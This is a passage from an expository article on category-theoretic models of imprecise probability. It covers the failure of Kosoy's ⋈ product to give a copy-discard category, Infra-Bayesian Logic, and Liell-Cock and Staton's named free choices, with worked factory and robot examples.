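Kosoy suspected that the notation had a natural description in category theory but didn't know what it was. Lynch took up the question in August 2023, starting with the composition that Kosoy writes as ⋈. For sets V and U of distributions, V ⋈ U is their free product, the set of all joint distributions whose projections lie in V and U.

Lynch proposed that ⋈ might make InfraStoch, his Kleisli category for sets of distributions, a copy-discard category. It couldn't be a Markov category, because he allowed the empty set, which gives a one-point space a second belief. He checked that ⋈ is associative and symmetric, and that combining a belief with the ordinary belief about a one-point space leaves it unchanged. Copying would come from ordinary functions. He noticed that ⋈ turns two precise distributions into a set of joint distributions, so ordinary independent products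 would not carry over to InfraStoch.

Later the same day, he reported that he had missed a condition. A side-by-side product has to be compatible with flattening, and without this the interchange law fails. He gave no example, but two fair coins provide one. The law requires that tossing the coins one after the other, each beside an idle wire, give the same result as combining the two tosses directly with ⋈. In the first case, each step combines a distribution with a certainty. Only one joint distribution has those projections, so the result is the independent product and the coins match with probability ½. In the second case, the chance of a match can be anything from 0 to 1.

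So ⋈ does not provide a copy-discard structure. Lynch had also hoped for a divergence, a measure of how far apart two arrows are. He found one only for a different operation, which was also only premonoidal. His questions about conditionals and about Kosoy's other compositions stayed open. Another researcher, Matteo Capucci, replied the next day that Mario Román and Elena Di Lavore had been thinking about similar things.

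Any product that treats idle wires in the usual way has the same difficulty as ⋈, because the interchange law would make the two ordered products equal, and for sets of distributions they aren't. Wittrock (2024), in *Towards Generalizing Probability Monads*, ran into the same problem with other models of imprecise probability. He expected his candidate monads not to be commutative and left open whether their Kleisli categories would at least be premonoidal.

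### Logic instead of boxes

*Infra-Bayesian Logic* instead uses category theory to build a formal language for writing down hypotheses. The length of a hypothesis in this language could then measure its complexity, so an agent could give simpler hypotheses more weight.

The language has types, which behave like spaces, and maps between them. The types form a category with finite products and coproducts. Every type X has a type of predicates on X, interpreted in the intended model as the homogeneous ultracontributions over X. A map from X to Y turns predicates on Y into predicates on X by pullback. "And" is intersection, and "or" is the closed convex hull of the union. "There exists" is the pushforward, which is the left adjoint of the pullback, and "for all" is the right adjoint.

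We can rebuild the earlier operations from these pieces. To push a belief about x along a map g, we write "there is an x that satisfies the belief and has g(x) = y". To combine beliefs about x and y, we pull both back to pairs (x, y) and join them with "and", which gives the symmetric product. A model of the language is a functor that preserves products, coproducts and the logical operations.

The hard part is finding a category of spaces for the model. With compact Polish spaces and continuous maps, pullback, "and" and "for all" can each fail to be continuous. For "and", consider the statements "x is 1/n" and "x is 0". They contradict each other for every n, but as n grows the first approaches the second, and the contradiction disappears in the limit. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* examines several other candidates and finds none that works for the full language, in which predicates can themselves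 have predicates. A first-order version on finite sets works, and it can describe infra-POMDPs with finitely many states, actions and observations.

### One choice or two?

Liell-Cock and Staton wanted diagrams in which independent boxes have no order and unused boxes can be deleted. They also wanted the usual rules for "if … then … else", including the rule that if both branches start with the same step, that step can be moved before the test. They use two small programs to show that these requirements cannot all hold if free choices are unnamed.

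The first program makes one free choice and then tosses a fair coin. One side of the choice gives red whatever the coin shows, and the other gives green on heads and blue on tails. Murphy's options are therefore certain red, an even chance of green and blue, and mixtures of these. The second program makes separate free choices for heads and tails. Murphy can now also choose red on heads and blue on tails, or green on heads and red on tails, so the set of options grows from a line segment to a quadrilateral.

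Yet the rules turn the first program into the second:

1. Move the coin toss in front of the choice.
2. Move the choice into both branches, heads and tails.
3. In the tails branch, rename the variable that holds the choice from x to y.
4. Add an unused choice of y to the heads branch and an unused choice of x to the tails branch.
5. Both branches now begin with the same two choices, so move these to the front.

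Any language that satisfies all the rules must give the programs the same meaning. The convex powerset monad gives them different meanings only because the first step is not valid for it.

Liell-Cock and Staton keep the rules and give each free choice a name. Renaming a variable in step 3 doesn't change the name of the choice it holds, so both branches still use the same choice and the derivation stops there. Naming the choices is a systematic version of the hidden switch behind the two slot machines.

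Let A be a finite set of names, and let 2^A be the set of all ways to set each name to true or false. A belief over X that uses the names in A is a function

t: 2^A → ΔX,

which gives an ordinary distribution for every setting. If a kernel k from X to Y uses a separate set of names B, then running t and then k gives, for settings s of A and s′ of B,

(t then k)(s, s′)(y) = Σ t(s)(x)·k(x)(s′)(y), over all x.

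The setting s′ is the same for every x, so Murphy can't change it after seeing x. A monad that carries labels in this way and combines them when flattening is called a graded monad. This one is commutative because everything is ordinary probability once the settings are fixed. To recover a set of distributions at the end, we let Murphy choose any distribution over the settings, which gives the convex hull of the distributions t(s).

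### The factory with a named choice

Suppose the inspector's probabilities are uncertain because nobody knows how strict the inspector is. A strict inspector passes good parts with probability 0.7 and faulty parts with probability 0.1. A lenient one passes them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. The network then has one named choice:

| Inspector | Call for a good part | Call for a faulty part | Overall |
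|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Lenient | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.26 |

The factory calls the supervisor for exactly 26% of parts, whatever Murphy does. A strict inspector disagrees more often about good parts and less often about faulty ones, and the two effects cancel.

The next table compares all the methods and gives the chance that the factory ships a part, which requires both the scanner and the inspector to pass it.

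| Method | Supervisor called | Part shipped |
|---|---|---|
| ⋈ for the two verdicts | [0, 0.40] | [0.30, 0.50] |
| Scanner first | [0.16, 0.36] | [0.32, 0.42] |
| Inspector first | [0.18, 0.34] | [0.32, 0.42] |
| Named strictness | 0.26 | [0.32, 0.42] |

For shipping, naming gives the same result as the ordered products. Leniency always raises the chance that a part ships, so Murphy has no reason to change his choice from one part to another.

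Liell-Cock and Staton prove that composing with names never gives a larger set of distributions than composing in the convex powerset monad. Unnamed composition amounts to giving the later stage a fresh copy of its names for each outcome it might receive. Strictness gets two names when the inspector comes first, one for good parts and one for faulty ones, and four when the scanner comes first, one for each combination of the part's state and the scanner's verdict.

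A narrower range is better only if its assumptions hold. The figure of 0.26 is correct if the inspector is equally strict with every part. If the inspectors can see the scanner's screen and let it influence their judgment, the four-name version is the right model, and a factory that planned for 26% might face 36%. Kosoy's notation can express fixed strictness by giving it its own vertex, with a solid arrow to the inspector. The diagram also needs dashed arrows from strictness to the source and the scanner, so that neither depends on it, and another dashed arrow from the scanner's verdict to the inspector.

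### Could the names be dropped afterwards?

Names add information that a set of distributions doesn't contain. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that treating two named beliefs as equal whenever they give the same set would break the diagrams. Suppose t and t′ use the same names. We toss a fair coin and output the outcome of t on heads and the setting of the names on tails. Each setting produces its own corner of the resulting set, and that corner determines what t does at that setting. If t′ differs from t at any setting, the same construction with t′ gives a different set. Treating t and t′ as equal would therefore mean treating different sets as equal.

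For kernels, there are two ways to ignore names, and each violates one of the requirements. We could call two kernels equal if, for every input, some change of names makes them agree. This leads back to the convex powerset monad, where order matters. We could instead require a single change of names that works for every input. Order then no longer matters, but the rules for "if … then … else" fail, because the two branches might need different changes.

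The construction handles finite outcome spaces and finitely many choices, and all its beliefs are crisp. The pump whose restart chance Murphy chose anew every day would need a new name for each day's choice. Liell-Cock and Staton leave programs with unboundedly many choices to later work.

### Later work with named choices

In *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Sarkis and Zanasi (2025) draw each named choice as an extra wire, separate from the inputs and outputs. The inspector's box would have one such wire, for strictness. For networks whose wires carry true or false, they give a complete list of rules for redrawing, so two diagrams have the same meaning exactly when the rules can turn one into the other. The free choice itself needs only one rule, which is that producing an unknown value and deleting it is the same as not producing it. They then add a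 box for conditioning on an observation.

*Composable Uncertainty in Symmetric Monoidal Categories for Design Problems* (2026) also keeps the source of uncertainty outside the boxes. It replaces each component of a design with a map from a parameter to a belief about that component, with beliefs given by a commutative monad.

Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, implemented their theory as a small language inside Haskell. If two steps in sequence use the same name for a choice, Haskell's type checker rejects the program, and the programmer must rename one of the choices. The language uses a standard method for exact inference that treats each coin toss as a variable with a fixed weight, and it represents a free choice as a variable whose weight stays open. With k names there are 2ᵏ extreme settings to try, so the language also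 offers gradient search and a faster calculation that may give bounds that are too wide.

One of their examples is a robot that needs two successful moves to cross a road. Each move has its own name and succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. After two moves, the probability that the robot has crossed is between 0.36 and 0.81, and the probability that it is in the middle of the road is between 0.18 and 0.48. If we compose the moves as infrakernels instead, Murphy can choose the second move's probability of success after seeing where the robot is. For example, he can choose a low probability if the robot has reached the middle and a high one if it hasn't. The range for crossing stays the same, but the probability of ending in the middle now ranges from 0.15 to 0.60.
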